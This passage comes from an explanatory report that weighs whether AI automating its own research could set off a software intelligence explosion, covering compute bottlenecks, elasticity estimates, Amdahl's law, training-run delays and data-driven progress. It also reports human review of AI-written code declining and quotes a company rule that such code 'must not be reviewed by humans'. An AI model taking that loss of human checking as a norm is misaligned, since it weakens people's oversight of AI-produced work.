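A sceptic could answer that progress depends on the number of experiments near the size of the largest training runs. On a fixed stock of chips, better algorithms don't increase that number, because they improve the largest models as well as the test models. Forethought replies that researchers may learn to extrapolate from smaller and smaller tests. It adds that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past ten years. Experiments near the size of the largest runs must therefore have become scarcer,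 yet progress has not slowed.

The historical part of this reply is weaker than it looks. A company that increases its budgets for experiments and final training runs by the same proportion can still afford as many near-frontier tests as before, whatever happens to the world total. If OpenAI had put all of its 2024 spending outside final training runs into tests that each cost 1 per cent as much as those runs combined, it could have paid for up to 900 of them. The number of researchers also rose over the decade, which could have hidden the effect of a growing shortage.

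Forethought also suggests that weak-link models may not fit AI research, because there are several routes to better AI and only one has to work. Researchers could build better software around an existing model, or have models produce their own training data. This is a good reason to doubt any single σ for all of AI research. But some of these routes also need a lot of computing power. Generating synthetic data, for example, competes with experiments for OpenAI's chips.

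Forethought ultimately relies on a judgement about the ceiling itself. It considers it implausible that unlimited superintelligent researchers would make software progress less than 10 times faster, and somewhat implausible that the limit is below 30. If compute and labour have equal weights, a ceiling of at least 30 puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. If compute has a weight of two thirds, a ceiling of 30 requires a ρ of about −0.12. Experience of AI research can inform this judgement, but nobody has experience of research with anything close to unlimited labour.

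### A fast start with a weak feedback

From this range, Forethought concludes that compute probably won't stop an explosion in its early stages. In its view, the choice of ρ between −0.2 and 0 matters little while total research labour is 10 to 1,000 times what people supply, but matters a lot from about 100,000 times. But even at 1,000 times, research would be about 32 times as fast with ρ = 0 and only 10 times as fast with ρ = −0.2.

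The feedback loop also depends on ρ early on, through how much the next increase in labour adds. After a hundredfold rise in labour with fixed experiments, the cases already differ a good deal:

| ρ | Speed after the jump | Research gained from 1% more labour | r needed for further acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.50% | above 2.0 |
| −0.1 | 7.7 | 0.39% | above 2.6 |
| −0.2 | 6.0 | 0.28% | above 3.5 |
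| −0.4 | 3.9 | 0.14% | above 7.3 |

Here r is the return to all research effort, before adjusting for a fixed supply of chips. Eth and Davidson's best guess was that r is between 1 and 4. At ρ = −0.2, research would be six times as fast after the jump, but it would then keep accelerating only if r were near the top of that range, or if experiments also came to need less computing power.

Forethought estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance of a software intelligence explosion, after accounting for compute bottlenecks. It defines the explosion as a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year on the same hardware, equal to about five years of progress at the recent pace. Epoch AI's view that an explosion is "unlikely" is compatible with much of that range, and Forethought isn't sure the two disagree about the conclusion.

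### Estimating σ from what laboratories buy

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to replace the manufacturing figure with one estimated from data on AI companies. The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

Their method uses changes in relative prices. Computing power became far cheaper over this period compared with researchers' time. If companies minimise their costs, the amount of compute they buy per employee should respond according to

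ln(K/H) = constant + σ · ln(w/p)

where K is research compute, H the number of employees, w the wage and p the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, so compute per employee rises sixfold whenever the relative price of labour doubles. On this estimate, labour and compute are strong substitutes, and no amount of extra thinking would run into a ceiling.

They then asked what would happen if researchers needed experiments near the size of the largest models. The second input in this version is the number of near-frontier experiments, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. The compute used in training runs grew faster than the price of computing fell, so these experiments became more expensive relative to wages. Companies kept paying for them instead of shifting towards labour, which suggests that labour and experiments are complements. The estimate of σ is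 −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

The results barely depend on which companies and years they include, but the choice between the two versions matters enormously:

| Estimate of σ | Research compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Standard error | 0.34 | 0.18 |
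| Standard error including doubts about the data | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| Different price for compute | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu say all their checks give similar results, but the 0.89 in the last row is below 1 rather than above it. If better algorithms make experiments cheaper, the price of experimenting has fallen by more than chip rental prices have. The same purchases then imply a weaker response to price, and so a lower σ. The standard error is about 0.1, so an elasticity of exactly 1 can't be ruled out. The estimate is also within the range that Forethought considers most likely. With equal weights, a σ of 0.89 would make research about 7 times as fast in the hundredfold case, with a maximum speedup of around 300 times.

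None of these figures deserves much confidence, because companies don't publish how much compute they use for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Their second version therefore assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. They recognise that this assumption could make the estimate badly wrong.

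The assumption also undermines a comparison between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu point out that if the simpler equation were correct, adding training compute to it should not change the estimate of σ. But they calculated research compute from training compute, so training compute appears on both sides of the equation. It accounts for nearly all the variation, and σ depends only on how staff numbers moved with relative prices. The estimate would therefore probably have changed even if the simpler equation were correct.

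The higher estimate, 2.58, may be too high. Companies may have bought more compute because larger models worked better and because investors gave them the money, in which case they would have bought much of it even if the price hadn't fallen. Whitfill and Wu tried to correct for this kind of bias by predicting relative prices from local wages, and got 2.77. But this doesn't remove the effect of the trend towards larger models, because local wages and model sizes rose over the same years.

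### Giving compute its share of the credit

Fixed compute can prevent self-sustaining acceleration even at σ = 1, where it puts no ceiling on research output. In that case, doubling labour multiplies research output by 2 raised to the power of labour's weight. Acceleration therefore sustains itself only if r times that weight is greater than 1.

The effect is large because chips take up much of a laboratory's budget. Suppose chips account for two thirds of a leading company's research costs and staff for the other third. If the company minimises its costs, labour's weight is a third. Doubling labour then raises research output by only 26 per cent, and the company needs eight times as much labour to double its output.

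*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of r by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. Their central values for three fields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed at those levels and nothing else limited research, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. Dividing these values by three gives an r of 0.4 to 0.6, at which progress would still jump when AI took over the research but would then slow down.

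The same estimates can therefore support an explosion or a fizzle, depending on whether any past progress is attributed to compute. Compute surely contributed something, since laboratories would hardly spend billions of dollars on experiments that added nothing. But a threefold reduction may be too large. It depends on a rough estimate of the budget, and if σ is above 1, labour's weight would rise as AI workers became plentiful. The calculation also assumes that experiments never get cheaper.

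### When better algorithms pay for more experiments

Some discussions of fixed chips no longer focus on estimating σ. The CES function describes how inputs combine at one moment, whereas an explosion depends on how today's discoveries affect later research. An alternative model raises effective labour and effective compute each to a fixed power, multiplies the results, and lets better algorithms increase both inputs.

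This alternative is fairly close to the CES model, since multiplying the inputs is the CES function with σ = 1, and one can put any CES function inside the idea production function. It adds a separate parameter, δ (delta), for the effect of algorithmic efficiency on experiments. When algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 per cent, the same chips can run δ per cent more useful experiments. Suppose research labour also rises by 1 per cent.

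If σ = 1, research output then rises by the weighted average of δ and 1. If σ is below 1, it eventually follows whichever input grows more slowly, as in Tadepalli's model. Multiplying by r gives the strength of the feedback, which must be above 1 for progress to keep accelerating. With r = 1.5 and a weight of two thirds for compute, the results are:

| δ | Feedback if σ = 1 | Long-run feedback if σ is below 1 |
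|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

If δ is 1, both inputs grow together and σ makes no difference. If δ is 0 and the inputs are complements, more AI labour can't sustain an acceleration. Whitfill and Wu derive this result for research on a fixed stock of chips. The only exception they find is a negative β, which would mean human researchers could have produced an explosion without AI. They consider that implausible.

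In the long run, then, how far the computing power needed per experiment falls matters more than how easily thinking can replace experiments. Most experiments involve training a model, so better training methods should reduce the computing power they need. But some improvements only make trained models more efficient to run, which gives the laboratory more AI researchers and few extra experiments. And if useful experiments have to stay near the size of the largest training run, δ is 0 when the number of chips is fixed, however good the algorithms become.

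Chan and colleagues think, based on limited data, that a software intelligence explosion is impossible if the compute needed for experiments grows in proportion to the largest training runs. They find the evidence mixed on whether it does. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at the frontier, but they can already make some predictions from very small models, and AI researchers may discover better methods of extrapolation.

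### Dividing the chips

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, treats computing power for experiments as scarce in AI 2027, its scenario of a very fast takeoff. In the scenario's *Compute Forecast*, the leading company uses 35 per cent of its computing power for experiments, 20 per cent to generate synthetic data, and only 5 to 10 per cent to run the AI researchers.

If the company has divided its chips to get as much research as possible, moving a few between experiments and AI labour would gain nothing. One per cent more experimental compute would then add 3.5 to 7 times as much research as 1 per cent more AI labour, so labour's weight would be only 12 to 22 per cent. With σ = 1 and no fall in the cost of experiments, progress could accelerate through software alone only if r were at least 4.5.

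The scenario also assumes that the company's total computing power grows. It eventually uses more than 20 times as much compute for training as in 2024, even though training takes a smaller share of the total. In reality, too, OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was projected to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. A rapid takeoff with plenty of new chips would therefore be weak evidence of what the same researchers could have achieved without those chips.

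### Finding out by experiment

Whitfill and Wu said in 2025 that they planned randomised trials to measure σ directly. Researchers could give similar teams the same problem and the same amount of time, randomly assign them different compute budgets, and measure how much each team improves an algorithm. Varying the number of AI assistants as well would show whether extra thinking makes up for a smaller compute budget.

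A second kind of experiment would test whether small experiments are enough. Researchers could search for improvements using small models, then check how much of each gain survives as models get larger. If gains found at a thousandth of the full scale usually survived, near-frontier experiments would be less of a bottleneck. Researchers could also retrain older algorithms on newer data, and newer algorithms on older data, because some apparent progress in algorithms may come from better data.

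Nobody appears to have published a trial that randomly varies compute budgets to measure σ. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues still called for more data on whether experiments have to grow as frontier models do. They also want companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Those figures would at least replace the fixed one-third ratio in Whitfill and Wu's data.

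Universities could afford trials with small models, but these would cover only part of the range of model sizes that matters. Testing whether an improvement works at the frontier requires a frontier-scale training run. Only a few companies can afford one, and they have commercial reasons to keep the results private.

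## Steps that AI does not speed up: judgement, review and waiting

Some parts of research take time however many chips and AI researchers a laboratory has. Someone has to decide which questions are worth asking, a colleague has to check the code, and a training run has to finish before anyone can study the model it produces. We can see how much these steps matter by treating a research project as a series of stages, each of which starts when the previous one ends.

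### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl argued that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a program that the processors can share. The same arithmetic applies to any work done in stages. Let u be the share of the original time that goes to stages AI doesn't speed up, and suppose the other stages become k times as fast. Then

speed-up = 1 / (u + (1 − u)/k)

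A project with eight weeks of thinking and programming followed by two weeks of waiting for results has a u of 20 per cent. If the thinking and programming become a hundred times as fast, the eight weeks shrink to about half a day. The two weeks of waiting remain, so the whole project is 4.8 times as fast. If the thinking and programming took no time, it would be 5 times as fast.

| Share of time not sped up (u) | Other stages 10 times as fast | Other stages 100 times as fast | Ceiling |
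|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |

A hundred times as many researchers would rarely finish one project's thinking a hundred times as fast. If crowding is as strong as in the earlier examples (λ = 0.5), they finish the thinking only 10 times as fast (k = 10), and the ten-week project as a whole 3.6 times as fast.

If research as a whole becomes 4.8 times as fast and the technology previously doubled once a year, growth returns to its old rate after 5.7 years when β is 0.2 and after 2.3 years when β is 0.5. These times are only a little shorter than the 7.1 and 2.9 years it takes when research needs only labour.

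The wait weakens the feedback loop far more. After the jump, thinking and programming take up only 4 per cent of the project's time, so 1 per cent more research labour speeds up the project by 0.04 per cent. Unless better AI also shortened the wait, progress would keep accelerating by itself only if r were above 26.

### Shortages and waits

Amdahl's law is the CES function with σ = 0.5 and weights equal to the shares of time. A slow step can therefore limit progress as much as a scarce complementary input does, but the two have different remedies. A laboratory that is short of chips can buy more, whereas a clinical trial that has to follow its patients for a year will take a year even with a hundred times as many doctors.

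Waiting limits progress mainly when one project needs the result of another. Twelve independent one-month projects can run side by side and finish in a month, but they take a year if each builds on the last. AI research includes both kinds of project. A laboratory can test many small changes to a training method at once, but it can't use the next generation of AI researchers until it has trained them.

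Reviewers' time is scarce, so each piece of work has to queue for review. A company can shorten the wait by paying for more of that time.

### Code arrives faster than people can review it

Software development offers the best data on what happens when AI speeds up one stage. Programmers submit code changes as pull requests, which a colleague usually checks before the changes become part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year.

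The company got there after ten months. The average active developer went from 21 to 44 pull requests a month, and the requests got longer, so people had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. He and colleagues compared developers before and after they adopted AI, allowed for company-wide trends, and estimated that AI itself had raised output about 1.5-fold.

Across the company, the number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. Review changed as follows:

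| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These shares imply that human reviewers left written comments on roughly two thirds more pull requests than before, but on a much smaller fraction of the total.

The work also piled up. Before the surge, nine in ten of the pull requests that received a written comment were finished within about 63 hours. That time peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. For all pull requests, it peaked at 66 hours and then fell, because more and more of them skipped human review, not because review got faster.

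The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But this coarse measure would miss many defects, as well as code that is getting harder to maintain. The company was also an unusually favourable case, because it put no limit on spending on AI tools and much of its code was new. Adopting AI raised output by 44 per cent in newer code repositories, compared with a statistically insignificant 12 per cent in older ones.

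Reviewers seem to be giving less attention to the code used in AI research too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public repositories of such code and found that people reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Comments per line fell for both kinds of pull request. The study could detect AI use only where it left traces, so it probably counted some AI-written code as human.

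*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites figures from the software vendor Faros AI covering more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98 per cent more pull requests, but review time rose by 91 per cent. These are a vendor's own figures, and teams that adopt AI heavily may differ from others in ways besides their AI use.

### From code to finished software

Reviewed code still has to become a product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the gain from AI remains at that stage. For a sample of more than 100,000 developers, they combined public activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with Microsoft's records of who used AI tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI, and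 compared the changes in their output.

The table shows the combined effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone:

| Measure of output | Multiple of level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, therefore rose by 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent.

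Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. AI can write code, but a person has to check it. If checking takes a fifth as long as writing, one person can produce at most five times as much, however fast the AI is. This is Amdahl's law again, with u = 20 per cent.

The shrinking gains fit an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort in the next. If the two had equal weight, unlimited output from one stage would raise the output of the next by only 26 per cent. But this elasticity describes software development and doesn't measure how well thinking can replace chips in AI research. The calculation also holds human effort in the later stages fixed, even though people who spend less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it.

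Counting releases may understate the gain. Pull requests rose much more than releases, so the average release may contain nearly twice as many changes as before. Demirer and colleagues examined four app marketplaces to see whether users benefited from the extra software. The number of new apps grew in three of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any. Either the additional apps were worse or people had not yet found them, and the data are consistent with both.

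Developers also chose when to adopt AI, perhaps because they were about to start a big project. Demirer and colleagues tried to correct for this by matching developers on their activity over the previous twelve weeks and by running the same analysis on coding tools without AI. Their data leave out most software companies write for their own use, which would include AI laboratories' internal code.

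### Deciding what is worth testing

Researchers, unlike reviewers, have to decide what to try and when to give up. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether AI can make these decisions. They gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. They then asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results.

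Researchers had submitted both papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other concerned how to detect when new data differ from a model's training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and additional computing credit for experiments.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed earlier research, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Humans only fixed a bug in the agent software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft. But the expert reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

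Both agents began with sensible hypotheses, similar to the human researchers' first ideas, but dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One had planned to explore for at least 36 hours but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers that the agents consulted found many of the faults that the human experts later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The agents also lost track of instructions, and both papers were over the page limit.

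Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. This suggests that they were limited by their judgement rather than by computing power, and that a longer deadline would not have helped much. A different system, GPT-5.6 Sol, made many of the same mistakes on one of the questions, but it spent the full $3,000 in just over two days, leaving little for the final experiments and the writing.

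Two cases prove very little, because an agent that could answer half of all such questions would still fail both a quarter of the time. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the researchers who designed the test are known to doubt that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They plan to repeat the test with more papers and newer models.

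It's also unclear how much AI progress depends on questions this open. Laboratories can make some improvements by pursuing a measurable target, such as training a model to the same level in less time, and agents are much better at that. A person could also choose the questions and leave the engineering to AI. The work would then go faster, but the time that person needs for each project would limit the speedup.

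The AI reviewers' success at finding faults suggests that laboratories could automate some of the judgement as well. But both papers were bad, so the test can't show whether those reviewers would recognise a good one.

### Waiting for a training run

Each step of a training run starts from the result of the last, so extra AI researchers can't simply divide the steps among themselves. Eth and Davidson count months-long training runs and limited compute for experiments as the two main obstacles to a software intelligence explosion. If each generation of AI takes three months to train and must help design the next, there can be at most four generations a year.

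They reply that better algorithms can shorten the runs. If training efficiency doubled between runs and the laboratory used part of each gain to save time, successive runs could last 100, 71, 50 and 35 days, each with 41 per cent more effective compute than the last. Even an infinite series of such runs would take less than a year in total. But the laboratory would have to double its training efficiency in less and less time, and with a fixed stock of chips it would give up some capability in each generation to get the next one sooner.

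Some improvements don't need a new model. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis of techniques that laboratories apply after the main training run, such as better prompts or software tools built around the model. Within particular domains, one such technique often helped as much as a fivefold increase in training compute.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which describes itself as a rough research note, tries to estimate the delay. The note's spreadsheet model gives these results:

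| Length of first training run | Effect on a software intelligence explosion | Duration, except with very extreme assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Takes about twice as long | More than 7 months |
| 100 days | Takes about three times as long | More than 10 months |

The delay is smaller if laboratories have shortened their runs by the time AI takes over the research. In Forethought's separate simulation, retraining made almost no difference. The size of the delay therefore depends heavily on the model used, but neither result suggests that retraining would prevent an explosion.

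While one model is training, researchers could also develop fifty improvements and include them all in the next run. The length of a run would then limit how often better AI researchers arrive, but each generation could improve more on the last. This works only if the improvements still help when combined.

### Friction and redesign

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, doubts that AI progress will keep accelerating, partly because improvements are difficult to combine. *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) describes three conditions for runaway self-improvement: AI must be able to keep improving itself, each generation must bring a bigger improvement than the last, and the process must not lose efficiency as it continues. Lambert expects AI to become central to its own development, but thinks friction will undermine all three conditions and make progress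 look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight.

One of his reasons is that agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together. He estimates that over 90 per cent of the challenge in the training after a model's main run is gaining the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, especially without making the model worse at other things. The two rejected papers fit this argument, since the agents could run experiments but struggled to turn them into good research.

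Lambert also argues that adding more agents and computing power causes more repetition, and that complex systems become harder to improve. These effects correspond to λ and β in the idea production function. They don't by themselves rule out an acceleration, because estimates of r already reflect both. AI's narrow skills are a stronger objection, because the estimates are based on people, whose skills are broader.

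To support his claim about complexity, Lambert quotes Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who pointed out that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. This evidence is weak because US firms' patents per unit of research spending have risen in recent decades.

The main counter-argument is that companies redesign or automate the stages that slow them down. Amdahl's law treats u as fixed, but once a stage takes up most of the time, speeding it up becomes the best way to save more. If the laboratory in the ten-week example also sped up three quarters of its remaining two weeks by a factor of 100, its total speed-up would rise from 4.8 to 17.

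The software company that doubled its pull requests did something similar when it introduced AI reviewers and automatic approval. The company StrongDM has gone further and gives its AI agents the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans," which is quoted in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). The paper also describes a dispute between people who see human review as the bottleneck and people who believe that humans must remain accountable at every step.

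Removing a stage saves time only if the stage was unnecessary or something else can do its job. A software company can often undo a bad change within hours, but an unchecked false result in research can mislead every project that builds on it, and the time saved on review may be lost later. A laboratory can shorten training runs but can't drop them if it wants a new model.

Once thinking and programming take almost no time, the speed-up is roughly 1/u, and it doubles if the laboratory halves the time everything else takes. Lambert and those who expect an explosion therefore disagree partly about how quickly u will fall. None of these studies measured u at a leading AI company, although Anthropic has begun to publish measurements of how much AI speeds up its research. A laboratory could estimate u by using its records to work out how long projects spend in each stage, and could repeat this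 every few months to see whether the slow stages were shrinking.

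## Why better algorithms may still need larger training runs and more data

A laboratory that could find better algorithms as fast as it liked would still have to turn them into more capable models. Most models of AI takeoff treat this step as a multiplication:

C = A · T

C is an index of the trained model's capability, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Doubling A raises C by the same amount as doubling T, so a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could raise C without limit by improving its software.

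The formula assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a huge one. If it saves more in a huge one, some of the progress that forecasters credit to algorithms would not have happened without bigger training runs.

### Savings that grow with scale

The usual estimate of algorithmic progress comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024). The paper compared more than 200 results for language models between 2012 and 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. In total, training became about 22,000 times as efficient.

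*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tried to trace that figure to particular algorithms. The researchers took a small modern language model, swapped one improvement at a time for an older technique, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same error. Most improvements saved less than half of the compute. All of them together made the model 7.9 times as efficient as a design from before 2017. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly duplicate one another. Adding published estimates for improvements the experiments left out, such as better data, raised the total to 76, which is still 290 times smaller than the figure they were trying to explain.

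They then looked for algorithms whose advantage grows with scale. They trained models of many sizes using the LSTM, a standard design for language models before 2017, and the Transformer, which replaced it. As training compute (T) rose, the avoidable part of the error fell in proportion to T^(−0.067) for the LSTM and T^(−0.093) for the Transformer. At these rates, halving the avoidable error takes about 31,000 times more compute with an LSTM but only 1,700 times more with a Transformer. The Transformer's compute advantage therefore grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in its training compute.

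Extending these trends to the compute of a notable model in 2023 gives the following savings:

| Change | Compute saved at 2023 scale | Share of the total gain, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes they counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Together | 3,360-fold | 100% |

The second row is the change from one rule of thumb for spending compute to another. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised spending most extra compute on larger models. In 2022, DeepMind's study of its Chinchilla model found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. Following the older rule wastes little compute in small runs but more and more in larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues assume that companies followed the older rule, but for many models this is unclear.

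On these figures, algorithms became 2.1 times as efficient each year for companies whose training runs kept growing. For someone who stayed with tiny runs of 10^16 operations, the gain may have been only about 20-fold over the whole period, or 1.3-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues quote higher rates from the study, 2.5-fold and 1.5-fold a year.

The rate of improvement also depends on which older algorithm is used for comparison. A mixture-of-experts model is a Transformer that uses only part of its network for each word. Such models appear to improve by 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs as companies train larger ones, but their rate of improvement relative to ordinary Transformers is zero, because they always reduce the compute needed by the same factor of two.

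The main weakness is the extrapolation. The largest model in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight chips. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) notes that the results had to be extrapolated across five orders of magnitude of compute. If the gap between the two exponents were 25 per cent smaller or larger, the total would be 485-fold or 35,860-fold, even if the curves still matched the measured results at small scale.

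The evidence that the gains depend on scale is much stronger than the evidence for how large they are. Gundlach and colleagues may even understate the effect, because they assume that mixture-of-experts models give a constant 2-fold saving. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which that saving grew with scale and reached 7-fold or 20-fold. Forethought also suspects that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, works badly below a certain scale because a weak model rarely succeeds, but nobody has measured this properly.

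### What it does to estimates of r

Dividing threefold yearly progress by the growth of company staff gave an r between 1.0 and 1.6. If algorithms improve only 1.5-fold a year when training runs stay small, the same division gives 0.4 to 0.6, which is too low for progress to accelerate by itself. This estimate is as naive as the original, but it shows how much of the case for an explosion could depend on growth in T.

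Epoch AI makes the same objection to nearly all existing models of a software intelligence explosion, which count gains from larger training runs as researchers' work. But Epoch AI also produced the estimate of tenfold yearly progress that gave an r above 2. After weighing both corrections, it considers an explosion less likely than it did before, but still puts the chance of a 100,000-fold software gain within a year at about 15 per cent. That falls within Forethought's range of 10 to 40 per cent.

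### If training compute stopped growing

Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version of scale dependence:

C = min(A, T) · T

Here, better algorithms raise capability only while A is below T. Beyond that point they need larger training runs before they help at all:

| A | T | Capability if C = A · T | Capability if C = min(A, T) · T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
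| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

With T fixed, capability cannot exceed T², so a software intelligence explosion would stall no matter how good the algorithms became. The algorithmic discoveries would still help once T increased. In the third row, a tenfold increase in T raises capability a hundredfold because the better algorithms are already available. Takeoff would therefore be delayed until new chips arrived, and would then be faster.

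The two formulas agree whenever A is no larger than T, so if algorithms have never been ahead of compute, the historical record fits both equally well.

Cunningham and colleagues counter that laboratories may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. A laboratory short of compute has little reason to look for methods that help only at a scale it can't reach, and it couldn't test them anyway. If the supply of chips stopped growing, AI researchers might look for ways to get more out of small runs, as university groups already do.

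The small-scale results count somewhat against this. Although universities have worked with small budgets for years, Gundlach and colleagues found savings of less than a hundredfold at small scale. But they tested techniques that became widely used, so they could have missed ones that help only small models, which laboratories with giant training runs would have had no reason to adopt.

An explosion on fixed chips would still take place at large scale, and those chips could be the largest cluster ever built. Forethought argues that more algorithms become useful as compute grows. If AI takes over research when training runs use 10^32 operations, it may find many algorithms that were useless at 10^27. An invention as good as the Transformer would then bring most of its gain at once, with no further growth in T. Forethought therefore thinks scale dependence can support either side, because it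 lowers the historical rate of progress at fixed compute but also makes that rate a worse guide to what researchers would find at a scale nobody has explored.

Epoch AI doubts that such inventions are easy to find, since people would probably have found them already. But it notes that AI capabilities improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute. That would be hard to explain if the extreme formula were right and algorithms had already caught up with compute.

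### Improving one of two algorithms

C = A · T also treats A as a single quantity. In Cunningham and colleagues' "growth spurt" model, training needs two processes whose compute costs add up, so overall efficiency is given by

1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

where AI improves A2 but not A1. Suppose both start at 1, so that A is 0.5. In a generous reading of the hundredfold case, a hundred times more research labour makes A2 a hundred times as high. Then 1/A = 1 + 0.01, so A rises to 0.99, or 1.98 times its old level.

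If A2 used to double once a year, β is 0.2 and λ is 1, this would take only about six weeks. It would produce one year's worth of ordinary progress, after which A2 could contribute almost nothing more. A further 1 per cent rise in A2 would raise A by only 0.01 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent at the start.

The feedback loop weakens in the same way. Let k be the percentage by which A2 improves faster when overall efficiency rises by 1 per cent. Progress in A accelerates only while the share of compute going to the process AI can improve is above

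(1 + β) / (1 + k)

With β = 0.2 and a strong loop of k = 2, the threshold is 40 per cent. The share starts at 50 per cent and falls to 40 per cent when A2 has risen by half, but overall efficiency has then risen by only 20 per cent. A2 would keep accelerating until it reached nine times its starting level. Anyone who measured only the process that AI was good at improving would therefore still see it accelerating long after overall progress had begun to slow.

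Some algorithms also have a natural limit on how efficient they can become. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. If kernels already use 50 per cent of the chip's capacity, research can at most double their speed. If they also account for only half of the cost, doubling their speed raises overall efficiency by a third.

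If AI later learned to improve A1 as well, progress would jump again, so takeoff could come as a series of bursts.

### How much of the progress came from data

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 were released almost six years apart but have fairly similar designs. If software improved tenfold a year, the newer model should be about a million times as efficient. Epoch AI finds it hard to believe that design changes explain a gain that large, and suspects that most of it came from better data.

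In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) makes the most direct argument that training data accounts for much of what forecasters call "algorithmic progress", a label they tend to apply to all progress that compute doesn't explain. Alibaba's Qwen3 performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2 with almost the same architecture, and he attributes the difference almost entirely to training data aimed at the skills that people test. He acknowledges that he has no detailed evidence, and proposes training old and new designs on old and new data to see where the gains come from.

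Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined published training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, trained models on the combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy sets of questions. At their largest scale, 10^19 operations, newer data reduced the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 12, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The combined improvement from 2019 to 2025 was about 15-fold, well short of the 44-fold improvement expected if the two gains multiplied.

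Gundlach and colleagues put the effect of better data at no more than threefold, but they measured how well their models predicted text. Training on a collection rich in textbooks may improve text prediction only a little while helping a great deal with exam questions.

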